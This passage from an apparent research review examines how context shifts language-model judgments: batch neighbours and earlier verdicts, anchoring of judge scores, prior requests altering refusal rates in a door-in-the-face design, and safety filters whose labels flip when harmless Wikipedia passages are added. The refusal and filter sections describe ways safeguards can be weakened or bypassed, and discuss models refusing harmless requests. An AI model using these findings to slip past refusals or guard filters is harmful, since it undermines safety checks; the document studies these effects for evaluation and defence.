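Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 49 queries, using GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, to test whether giving the model a personality would reduce the effect. Instructions to act like a very agreeable person reduced it in all eight setups for both Llama models, but in none for GPT-3.5. The results can't show whether the reversal happened again, because the study measured only the absolute difference between the average target scores after good and bad passages. A difference of 0.3 could mean that targets averaged 1.8 after good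 passages and 2.1 after bad ones, or the reverse. The difference would also fall to zero if a personality made the model give every passage the same score.

### Toxic replies and harmful sentences

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found contrast in judgments of harm, meaning that neighbouring text pushed the models' verdicts away. It took replies that human raters considered toxic and compared how often models flagged them when the comment being answered (the parent) was toxic and when it was civil.

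| Model and prompt | Flagged, toxic parent | Flagged, civil parent |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, without the parent | 68% | 65% |
| Haiku, with the parent | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen, with the parent | 17% | 27% |

Without the parent comments, Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged a slightly larger share of the replies to toxic comments than of the replies to civil ones. Showing it the parents reversed this order. Civil parents raised the share of replies flagged by 8 points, while toxic parents raised it by only 1. The reversal therefore seems to come more from civil parents making toxic replies look worse than from toxic parents making them look better.

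This result is useful because the models saw the parent comment's text without a verdict on it. But a parent can change what a reply means, since an angry reply may be self-defence if the parent is an insult and is an unprovoked attack if the parent is polite. Some of the apparent contrast may therefore come from reading the conversation correctly, and that part wouldn't carry over to a batch of unrelated comments.

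*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) suggests that neighbours pull a model's verdict towards them. Models looked for harmful sentences in long inputs, and they found a larger share of the harmful sentences when these made up more of the input. The share of flagged sentences that were harmful also rose, but that is less informative because even a model that flagged sentences at random would be right more often in a text with a higher proportion of harmful sentences.

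A harmful sentence was more likely to be flagged when it had more harmful neighbours, as assimilation predicts. This result is harder to explain in other ways, but finding sentences in a long text is partly a search task. A model may miss a lone threat among thousands of words without judging it harmless, and it may search more carefully once it has found several.

### Long histories of "yes" and "no"

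In 2026 Sid-Ali Temkit tested how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones, in about 84,000 calls to 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a comment was appropriate, a meal was healthy or some code was ready for use. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with their answers. Those earlier answers were about 90% "no", about 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also correct, so a history of mostly "no" answers about comments contained mostly inappropriate comments.

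The numbers don't clearly support the summary in the project's public repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, which describes the result as "Assimilation, not contrast". Temkit's bias score is the probability of the history's more common answer after the model has seen the history, minus the probability of that answer in a fresh conversation. A positive score should therefore mean assimilation, but the average was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points away from the history. Temkit nevertheless describes it as a shift towards the history.

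| History | Average score | Meaning under the definition | Temkit's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | Fewer "no" answers | More "no" answers |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | More "yes" answers | More "yes" answers |

Other details of the study support the definition. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate all ten times in fresh conversations. After ten turns of mostly "no", it called the comment appropriate all ten times. Temkit scores this shift as −1, so a negative score here means fewer "no" answers.

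On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 and 0.14 in fresh conversations. After 50 turns of mostly "no", the average score was −0.39. This can't be a fall in the probability of "yes", because a probability of 0.14 can't fall by 0.39. Temkit also measured the probability of "yes" directly and found that it rose in both models after both kinds of history.

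At least for these two models and this task, a run of "no" verdicts made "yes" more likely (contrast), and so did a run of "yes" verdicts (assimilation). Balanced histories also shifted the answers, by about as much as the "no" histories did, so perhaps any history of verdicts makes these models more lenient. The direction across all 12 models remains unsettled because the published averages depend on the disputed sign. Recounting the raw answers, which Temkit has made public, could settle it.

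The size of the effect is clearer than its direction:

- The most common answer changed in about 15% of the combinations of model, question and history, and in about 11% of those about comments.
- The average shift was 13.5 points on questions where the model's answers varied a lot in fresh conversations, and 4.1 points where they never varied.
- On average, 50 turns of history had no more effect than 5.
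- The evidence was weakest for content moderation. The average shift was 3 points, and the interval that allows for the choice of comments includes zero.

Temkit also concludes that five one-sided turns have the same effect wherever they appear in a conversation of 50, but the experiment doesn't show that those five turns had any effect of their own. The other 45 turns formed a balanced history, and a fully balanced history of 50 turns shifted the same two models just as much on the same code questions.

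### Scores shown to a judge

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has just seen pulls the next number they give towards it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for it in eight models that graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

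Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. The table shows five of the eight.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The two increases in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The change also varied with the kind of text, as scores fell on average by only 0.05 for code reviews but by about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers.

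The lower scores may not reflect a pull towards the previous score, even though they moved in its direction. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the note greatly shifted the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each possible score, while changing the previous score within the failing range had little further effect. If the number itself had caused the drop, a previous score of 0.5 should have lowered the grade more than one of 3.5. The models may instead have treated the note as a sign that the text had already failed once. A version with passing scores would help separate these explanations, because a pull should then raise the grades of weaker texts.

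A test on a company's classification data, for which people had supplied the correct labels, gives better evidence of a pull. When the model was shown a wrong label, it changed 10.2% of its correct judgments to that label. General suspicion of the item wouldn't explain why the model chose that particular label.

In both experiments the earlier verdict was about the target itself, so a verdict about a neighbouring request could have a weaker pull or work differently.

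### Editing texts and verdicts separately

Xie and Alanwar separated the two influences by stopping a model partway through a batch, just before it wrote the target's rating. They then changed either the neighbours' texts or the ratings the model had already written, and measured the probability that the target's rating would reach the decision threshold. They did this for 200 targets in each task, once with the target 13th of 25 and once with it last.

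The replacement texts and ratings came from a batch with different neighbours. Across harm and grading, replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26%. These are the figures for harm:

| What changes | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4 | Granite | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts | 11% | 15% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Neighbours' texts | 13% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
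| Both | 9% | 10% | 11% | 16% | 15% |

Both channels clearly matter, but their effects don't add up. Suppose new texts alone raise the probability of a flag by 10 points, and new verdicts alone raise it by 5. If the two contributed separate amounts, changing both would raise it by 15. Xie and Alanwar measured the departure from this sum:

J = (change from both) − (change from texts) − (change from verdicts)

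J would be zero if the effects were additive. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the average of J² was 1.8 to 2.6 times the average squared change from a single replacement.

Four completely unrelated contexts would give a ratio of 2. The experiment uses four probabilities: one with the original texts and verdicts, one with new texts, one with new verdicts and one with both new. If these varied independently, each with variance s², the difference between two of them would have variance 2s², and J, which combines all four, would have variance 4s². Changing only the texts or only the verdicts was therefore almost like giving the target an entirely new batch.

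None of these figures shows the direction of the effect. Xie and Alanwar also made two more extreme edits that reveal more about it, setting every earlier verdict either to 0, the mildest rating, or to 4, the most severe. The table compares the results for harm with the share of comments that each model normally flags in batches. The normal share for Qwen3-8B comes from an earlier sample.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4 | Granite | GLM-4 |
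|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments normally flagged | 60% | 64% | 31% | 43% | 48% |
| Decisions changed by verdicts of 0 | 62% | 69% | 25% | 32% | 53% |
| Decisions changed by verdicts of 4 | 28% | 19% | 54% | 50% | 40% |

Earlier ratings of 0 pull many of Qwen3-4B's verdicts towards them, which is assimilation. With these ratings present, 62% of the model's decisions changed. Contrast would make the target look worse, so it could only add flags, and only to the 40% or so of comments that Qwen3-4B otherwise leaves unflagged. The remaining changes must be flagged comments that lost their flag. The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-8B.

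For Gemma-4, the ratings of 4 show that neighbours pull the verdict towards them. If neighbours pushed it away, these ratings could only remove flags. Gemma-4 flags 31% of comments, so at most 31% of its decisions could change, but 54% did. The counts for Granite and GLM-4 are too close to the limits to show a direction by themselves.

The normal shares come from all 2,000 comments and the edited ones from 200, so the comparison is approximate, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points. A larger concern is that a model would hardly ever write only 0s or only 4s, and Xie and Alanwar don't base their conclusions on these edits. Smaller edits fit the same pattern, though. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 25% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and raising them by one changed 12%, while for Gemma-4 the figures were 13% and 17%. Assimilation would produce this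 difference, since Qwen3-4B has more flags to lose and Gemma-4 has more to gain.

Earlier verdicts seem to matter mainly when the model can see the comments they apply to. The models aren't just repeating the last digits they wrote. Xie and Alanwar also replaced each neighbour's text with a dash and set the earlier verdicts to 0. Only 13% of Qwen3-4B's decisions then changed, compared with 62% when the comments were still there. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 10% and 69%.

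### Could texts push while verdicts pull?

These results suggest the hypothesis that severe neighbouring texts lower the target's rating, while high ratings for those neighbours raise it. A single process could produce both effects if a model uses the unfinished batch to set how strictly it rates.

A model's rating of the earlier example, "Nobody asked you, clown", may depend on both the severity of the preceding comment and the rating that comment received. If the model has just rated a death threat 2, its standard looks lenient, and it may rate the insult 0. If it rated the threat 4 instead, it may rate the insult 2. This is assimilation, because a higher rating for the same neighbour raises the target's rating. If the model gave a mild complaint a 2, its standard looks harsh, and it may rate the insult 3. The difference between this case and the first is contrast, because a more severe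 neighbour with the same rating lowers the target's rating.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The toxicity study changed only the text beside the target and found contrast. The extreme edits changed only the verdicts and produced assimilation in at least three models. A model also can't infer how strict the standard is from a rating of 0 for a dash, which would explain why the verdicts lost most of their effect when dashes replaced the texts.

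The hypothesis could also explain why, in seven of the ten combinations, changing both texts and verdicts had less effect than changing either one alone. A model usually gives severe comments high ratings, so the two influences would partly cancel out in an ordinary batch, but not when an experimenter changes only one of them.

But Xie and Alanwar suggest a simpler explanation, that texts and verdicts that don't belong together may disturb the model. They compared the two matched contexts, where texts and verdicts came from the same batch, with the two mismatched ones. In 349 of 3,991 cases, the probability of a flag was either more than 20 points higher in both mismatched contexts than in both matched ones, or more than 20 points lower. In 95% of those cases, the mismatched probabilities were closer to 50%, so the model was less certain.

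If texts and verdicts simply pushed and pulled the rating by separate amounts, this could not happen, because one mismatched context would tend to raise the rating and the other to lower it. The 349 cases are 9% of the total but account for 40% of the sum of J², so the hypothesis describes at most part of what happens.

The hypothesis also predicts little about ordinary batches unless we know whether the neighbours' texts or their verdicts have more influence. It can explain the contrast in relevance scores if the texts do, and the assimilation in the search for harmful sentences if the verdicts do. Like Schwarz and Bless's inclusion/exclusion model, it can fit either result after the fact.

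### An experiment to separate them

Xie and Alanwar ran an experiment close to the one needed to answer this question, but they don't report whether harmful neighbours raised or lowered the ratings. They placed 144 borderline comments among either benign or harmful neighbours, in batches of 16, and tested a closed model and their five main open models. The neighbours affected the verdicts of every model except GLM-4, whose probabilities changed but whose ratings rarely reached the threshold.

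A decisive version would also control the verdicts. Researchers would put each borderline comment after the same mild or severe neighbours and write low or high ratings beside them, whatever the model would have given. The four combinations separate the main possibilities:

| Neighbours | Ratings written beside them | Target's rating if texts push and verdicts pull | If both pull | If both push |
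|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | In between | Lowest | Highest |
| Mild | High | Highest | In between | In between |
| Severe | Low | Lowest | In between | In between |
| Severe | High | In between | Highest | Lowest |

If mismatched ratings mainly disturb the model, the middle two rows should instead show probabilities closer to 50%, with no consistent rise or fall.

The experiment would need a condition in which the model reads the neighbours but rates only the target, to show the effect of the neighbours' texts alone. It would also need a balanced set of neighbours, since Temkit's balanced histories shifted answers too. Researchers should present each set of neighbours in several random orders, because order alone causes most flips in ordinary batches. They should also test crude insults and death threats separately, since moderate and extreme neighbours can shift people's judgments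 in opposite directions.

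## Does an earlier request change whether the next one is refused?

An earlier request can make a model much more or much less likely to refuse the next one, depending on the model, what came before and what the new request asks for. The best evidence comes from Jordan, who sent nine commercial models the same requests with and without an earlier turn.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, followed one 86-turn conversation in which a model kept refusing to evaluate its own provider but readily evaluated other companies. A single conversation can't show whether the earlier turns contributed to those refusals, and Lee doesn't claim that they did. Testing this would require making the same requests without the earlier turns.

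### One request in four settings

Jordan wrote 60 requests with the help of language models. Each asks for a negative opinion about one kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its long-standing problems. The user makes clear that an opinion is enough and wants a single name. Each model received every request ten times in each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the user asks first |
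|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing |
| Harmless question | A factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer |
| Larger version | A ranking of every advertising agency, presented as objectively correct, with a statement that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed |
| Unrelated refusal | The larger version of a request on another subject, such as airlines |

The model wrote its own reply to the first message, and that reply stayed in the conversation. The target request came next, worded exactly as in the cold condition. Two models from other companies labelled each final reply without seeing the earlier turns, and a request counted as answered only if both judged that the user had got what they asked for. A human reader checked 100 replies and agreed with 91% of the labels that both models had given.

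These are the shares of requests that each model answered in the first three conditions:

| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
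| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

After the larger version, Opus 5 answered more than twice as many requests as it did cold, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost none. Their cold rates were similar, so those rates don't explain the difference. Four of Anthropic's five models answered more requests than they did cold, and the fifth, Haiku 4.5, answered fewer. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are small enough to be due to chance. Newer models didn't always show larger increases, since Opus 4.8's was smaller than Opus 4.5's.

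The two extreme models also often moved in opposite directions on the same request. For 29 of the 60 requests, the larger version made Opus 5 more willing to answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing. It made both models more willing for only two requests, and there were no requests for which it made both less willing.

Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four cold trials. Requests selected this way tend to be answered more often the next time even if nothing has changed, so using those trials as the baseline would have exaggerated the gain. Jordan therefore measured the cold rate again.

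Opus 5's result is harder to interpret because it fully refused the larger version in only 57.5% of these conversations. In many of the others, it had already supplied part of the ranking. It then answered the target at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a full refusal. The gain remains when we leave out the partial answers, because the targets that followed full refusals were also ones that Opus 5 seldom answered without an earlier request. Comparing each of these targets with its own baseline rate still gives a rise of 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting.

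All 60 requests have the same form and are in English, so these percentages don't describe refusals in general. They describe the models as they were in August 2026, and eight of the nine are services that the companies can update without changing the name.

### After a harmless question

Asking the harmless question first lowered the share of requests answered for all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The drops for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, because these models answered so few requests without the earlier question that their shares could not fall much.

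It isn't clear why such an ordinary question should matter. A factual answer may set a standard for the rest of the conversation, so a model that has just listed the services of advertising agencies may be less likely to make an accusation it can't support. That would also explain why the fall didn't appear when Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks, few of which ask for an opinion. In that test, a harmless first question made no difference or helped slightly.

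So there is no sign that conversation in general makes models refuse more. The four conditions also don't match the earlier example of the nurse who spent an hour plotting a murder mystery, because her requests were not neutral and the model did not refuse them.

Using the harmless question as the baseline instead of the cold rate would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models. Haiku 4.5, for example, answered 13.8% of requests after the larger version, which is well above the 0.3% it answered after a harmless question but well below its cold rate of 29.8%.

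### After an unrelated refusal

The rise on Opus 5 may occur because refusing any request makes the model more accommodating, or because the model responds to the user's retreat from the larger request. The unrelated refusal separates these explanations because the model refuses something extreme, but the target request is not a smaller version of it. Jordan ran this comparison with new cold conversations, so its baselines differ slightly from those above.

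| Model | Change from cold after an unrelated refusal | Further change if the first request was the target's larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +16.8 points | +21.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | +22.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | +8.2 |

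The models differ mainly in the first column, where an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer and five others less willing. The changes for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 could be due to chance. One refusal was enough to produce these shifts, whereas Temkit's rating tasks used at least five earlier verdicts.

Every number in the second column is positive, although those for GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too small to rule out chance. Jordan concludes that models generally respond well to a concession, even when the refusal before it has made them less willing overall. But the unrelated refusal also changes the subject, which might itself make a model more cautious. Adding a condition with a harmless question on another subject would show how much of the second column comes from the change of subject.

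### The same sequence with people

Psychologists call this sequence the door-in-the-face technique. Robert Cialdini and colleagues described it in 1975 after asking students to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. They first asked some of the students to work with one of the young people for two hours a week for at least two years. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany with the same requests.

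| What the student heard first | Agreed to the zoo trip, 1975 | Agreed to the zoo trip, 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 38% |
| A similarly small request | 33% | 30% |
| The much larger request, which the student refused | 54% | 51% |

The original experiment had only 72 students, Oliver Genschow writes in an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists. The replication had 410. Genschow and colleagues left out people who accepted the larger request. If anything, this makes the effect look smaller, since those people would probably have agreed to the zoo trip too.

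Across the wider literature, the effect is reliable but small. According to the reviews that Jordan cites, it depends on making the second request without delay and can reverse when a different person makes that request. The technique is also better at getting people to agree than to act. In a review reported by Medical Xpress (2012), people readily agreed to the smaller request but were much less likely to hand over the money. This gap doesn't arise when a model is asked for an opinion, because the model agrees by giving one.

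Cialdini proposed that people feel they owe the other person a concession in return. Contrast may also explain the effect, since two hours at the zoo seems small next to two years of volunteering. But contrast alone should make the zoo trip seem just as small when someone else asks for it. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and guilt and a sense of social responsibility also have some support.

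The unrelated refusal also has a human parallel. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), people who had turned down a long survey were less likely to agree to a shorter one for a different organisation. About 22% agreed, compared with 33% of people who had received no earlier request. The 22% is only 7 of 32 people, so the evidence is thin. The proposed explanation is that people who have just refused come to see themselves as someone who doesn't do such things. Five of the models moved in the same direction as these people, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 moved in the opposite direction.

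The human finding is a poor guide to any particular model. Opus 5 gained 36.5 points from the larger version, nearly three times the gain in the German replication. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23 points in conditions where people usually become more willing.

### Refusals from public benchmarks

Requests for opinions about advertising agencies are not typical of what models refuse, so Jordan also collected 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and sent them to six of the models with no earlier request in the conversation. About half of Opus 5's apparent refusals were blocks by Anthropic's input classifier, and Jordan excluded these blocks.

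The models' refusals were fairly stable. When Jordan sent the refused prompts that weren't harmful four more times, between 2 and 15% got a mix of refusals and answers, depending on the model. The experiment used these borderline prompts because an earlier turn seemed most likely to change their outcome. A pilot with Haiku 4.5 supports that choice, since the larger version made little difference to prompts the model had consistently refused.

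No model became significantly more willing to answer the borderline prompts after the larger request. GPT-5 mini had the biggest rise, at 4 points. Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 prompts that could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 16 points in the conversations where it had actually refused the larger request, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Unrelated refusals also lowered the share of prompts answered by every model with at least 20 prompts, including Opus 5, even though they had made it more willing to answer in the main experiment.

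Jordan thinks the two sets of requests differ mainly in what the user would receive. The 60 opinion requests lead only to an opinion, while more than 90% of the refused benchmark prompts ask for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. To test whether this matters, Jordan took 265 borderline prompts that asked for something usable and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten prompts in all four cold trials.

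Some of these prompts would have received four answers by luck, since the models had only sometimes refused the originals. Jordan estimated from the earlier refusals that luck would account for about 29 of the 265, so the rewriting clearly had a large effect. But the rewriting changed both the wording and what the user would receive. A fair control would reword the original request without changing what it asks for, and nobody has run one. The rewritten prompts also came only from the harmless and controversial parts of the test sets.

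This change to the target itself affected refusals more than any earlier turn in these experiments. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that refusals of harmful questions can also weaken when other questions are batched in the same prompt.

### Does a model keep to the scope of its refusal?

Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with what its earlier refusal covered. If it declines to rank every advertising agency because no such ranking could be objectively correct, it can still give an opinion about one agency without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write ten fake reviews, that refusal also covers a request for one.

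This fits the broad pattern, in which a retreat helped with some opinions but not with usable content. It also fits a comparison across six models, in which prompts were labelled by what they asked for without knowledge of the results. When the larger version came first, the share of answers rose by 20.5 points for prompts seeking explanations or opinions and fell by 11.7 points for those seeking usable content. However, each prompt ran only once per condition, and a separate estimate, from 39 pairings of a model with an explanation or opinion prompt, gave a rise of only 6.4 points, which could be chance.

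The more direct tests give the explanation less support. Before the main experiment, Jordan predicted that Opus 5 would reverse refusals it had made because it would be guessing, but not those it had made for moral reasons. The data couldn't test this because there were no refusals that both model-based coders attributed to a moral reason. They agreed that lack of knowledge was the reason for 53 of the 60.

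The text of the refusals provided another test. Models often end a refusal by offering to do something else, and sometimes that offer already covers the smaller request. If scope matters, such an offer should make the model more likely to answer that request. The odds of an answer were about five times higher after a matching offer, but this association largely vanished once Jordan allowed for what the request asked for and whether the model had actually refused the larger version. In the five cases where a matching offer came before a request for usable content, the model never became more willing.

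The scope of an earlier refusal also can't explain two of the main results. A harmless question lowered the share of requests that each model answered, even though it involved no refusal. A refusal to rank airlines made five models less likely to discuss advertising agencies, which that refusal didn't cover.

The idea that a model tends to keep behaving as it did in its last reply is looser but covers more of the evidence. Opus 5 nearly always answered the target after partly answering the larger version, and five models refused more after refusing something unrelated. But Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing to answer after an unrelated refusal, so something else must outweigh this tendency in them. Jordan suggests that they may judge a modest request reasonable by contrast with an extreme one.

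Another possibility is that some models recognise the retreat as a tactic and resist it. None of the 5,400 replies that followed the larger version mentions a persuasion tactic, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because a model could react to a tactic without mentioning it.

Researchers could test this better by writing the earlier refusal themselves. One version could decline only to describe a ranking as objective, and another could decline to criticise any named company. Every model would then receive the same request for an opinion. If the scope of the refusal matters, models should answer more often after the narrower one. Using identical refusals would also show whether models differ in how they react to a refusal or only in how they word one.

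### Harm and refusal inside the model

The steering test described earlier suggested that a model's refusals can change while its harmfulness judgment stays the same. Harm may have mattered little in Jordan's main experiment, because the usual reason for refusing was that the model would be guessing.

Zhao and colleagues, who ran that test, also compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. One was the last token of the user's instruction. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished. They looked at cases where harmfulness and refusal had come apart:

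| | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction that the model answered | Resembles harmful instructions | Resembles instructions the model answers |
| Harmless instruction that the model refused | Resembles harmless instructions | Resembles instructions the model refuses |

In many of these cases, the model seems to have judged harmfulness correctly but still made the wrong decision about whether to answer. Earlier turns come before both the judgment and the decision, so they could affect either one.

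The language of a request, for example, can affect refusal more than it affects the detection of harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model that works in English and several Indian languages. The model detected harm in all of them, mostly in its middle layers, but refused more often in some than in others. The change in activity that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in the late layers and was almost unrelated to the harm signal. The cosine between their directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, stayed between −0.10 and 0.10. However, the signals were somewhat stronger in English, so differences in detection may account for part of the unevenness in refusals.

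In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked what information a refusal draws on. The main test used OLMo-3, a small open model, and 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. Copying all of the relevant internal activity from one request to the other shifted both the model's moral judgment and its tendency to refuse. Copying only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the shift in judgment but only 24% of the shift in refusal. Most of the shift in refusal therefore came from other internal activity, and the moral content that did affect refusal was mainly a signal of harm.

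The gap between the two figures is uncertain because there are so few pairs, and other models differ. In Llama 3.1, the corresponding shares were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal, so its refusals depended on moral content about as much as its judgments did. An earlier turn that changed how Llama judged a request would probably also change whether it refused.

Even when the refusal and harmfulness signals are distinct, they usually rise together. Comparing refused and answered requests can exaggerate the link, because the refused ones are generally more harmful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by extracting a refusal signal from harmful prompts alone, some of which the model had refused and others it had answered. That signal still distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary maths problems.

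An earlier request could therefore make the next one seem more harmful, which would usually raise both its harm rating and the chance of a refusal. It could also affect the refusal without changing the harm rating, for example through the model's tendency to repeat its last decision. These studies of internal activity show that the second effect is possible, but not how often it occurs, because none of them varied the earlier turns of a conversation.

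Researchers could test whether earlier requests affect the next one by copying a conversation just before the next request. In one copy they would send the request, and in the other they would ask the model how harmful answering it would be. Repeating both steps without the earlier turns would show whether those turns had changed the model's refusal, its stated judgment or both.

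## Are dedicated safety filters steadier than general models?

Dedicated safety filters don't appear to be steadier than general models, even though their only task is to label text as safe or unsafe. Harmless encyclopedia passages can change a filter's labels. Filters can also keep a label when new information should change it.

### What a filter reads

Most filters are language models that a company has trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. The filters listed in *TRACE* (2026) include Llama Guard, which is built from Llama, ShieldGemma, from Gemma, and Qwen3Guard, from Qwen3. Most of the listed filters have 12 billion parameters or fewer. As with other language models, anything in the prompt can affect their output, including the label.

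The prompt that She and colleagues used for input filters contains a list of 16 kinds of unsafe content, the conversation, and an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" user message. If software has already pasted retrieved documents into that message, the filter must identify which part the user wrote.

An output filter sees the response as well as the request, which can make it much better at detecting harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested filters on pairs of requests and responses, of which 3.6% were harmful. The paper's score measures how well a filter picks out the harmful pairs, and guessing would score about 0.036. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.037 from the request alone and 0.252 with the response. WildGuard, another open filter, rose from 0.041 to 0.615.

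Some filters read a whole conversation, but many don't. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested four open filters that keep no record of earlier turns, so it ran them on each turn separately. Earlier turns can't affect the judgments of a filter used this way, but the filter also can't detect a harmful plan spread over several messages.

### Adding harmless documents

She and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they turned into filters with the same prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used a search program to find the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each query. Each filter labelled the query first alone and then together with the passages. The passages were harmless, so the correct label was "unsafe" both times.

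The test of output filters used 54,179 responses collected from eight chatbots. The passages were added only to the query shown beside each response, and the response itself stayed the same.

| | Input filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of labels that flipped | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips that undid a correct label | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

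The average share of harmful queries that passed as safe rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst as an input filter. It changed its judgment on 24% of the harmful queries, newly missing about 22% and newly catching only about 2%.

Both general models flipped their judgments of queries less often than any Llama Guard did. On responses, GPT-oss-20B became the least steady of the five models, and Llama Guard 4 became the steadiest of the Llama Guards. A filter's steadiness on queries therefore doesn't reliably predict its steadiness on responses, or the reverse.

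She and colleagues also tested the filters on 1,569 harmless queries from sets designed to catch overcautious models. The passages flipped about 14% of the input filters' labels, but only a third of those flips made a correct label wrong. The passages seem to have pushed labels towards "safe" whatever the query, so the filters raised fewer false alarms but missed more harm. This looks like assimilation to harmless neighbours, though the researchers suggest that extra text may instead make a filter uncertain, and that an uncertain filter defaults to "safe". The output filters showed no such one-way push. Of the 200 output flips checked by hand across both sets of queries, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

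### One passage or ten

A single passage caused most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, the least steady output filter, flipped on 12.4% of responses with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other output filters changed less. But counting flips alone understates the damage that further passages did to some input filters. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips undid a correct label, so they were almost balanced by flips that corrected a wrong one. With ten passages, the share undoing a correct label rose to 95%, and for Llama Guard 3 it rose from 50% to 75%.

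Passages picked at random from Wikipedia also caused flips. As input filters, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped less often with random passages than with relevant ones, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often. A different search program lowered most of the flip rates, but many flips remained.

Some of the jump between no passages and one may come from the template added with the first passage, which tells the chatbot to answer using its own knowledge and the documents. She and colleagues don't report testing the template without documents, or repeating an unchanged prompt to measure ordinary variation. But the passages must have some effect, because replacing relevant ones with random ones changed the flip rates.

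Longer reasoning helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points for queries and 1.5 points for responses. GPT-oss-20B often reached its token limit before giving a verdict, so its results were unusable. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, likewise found that explicit reasoning did not improve rule-following and could make it worse.

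A warning to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for all five output filters but only three of the five input filters. For four of the input filters, it raised the share of flips that were wrong.

### How these flip rates compare with batching

The closest comparison in Xie and Alanwar's experiments is between grading items singly and in batches of five, where 9 to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed. The filters' range of 3 to 24% overlaps with this, but we can't tell from these figures which kind of model is steadier. She and colleagues' main test used queries chosen for being harmful, which probably included fewer borderline cases than ordinary comments would. That should lower the flip rate. However, because baselines are missing, some of the flips may have nothing to do with the passages.

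In the filter experiment, each filter wrote a single label per prompt without seeing any earlier ratings. Earlier ratings therefore can't explain why its labels flipped, and the added text was enough to flip them.

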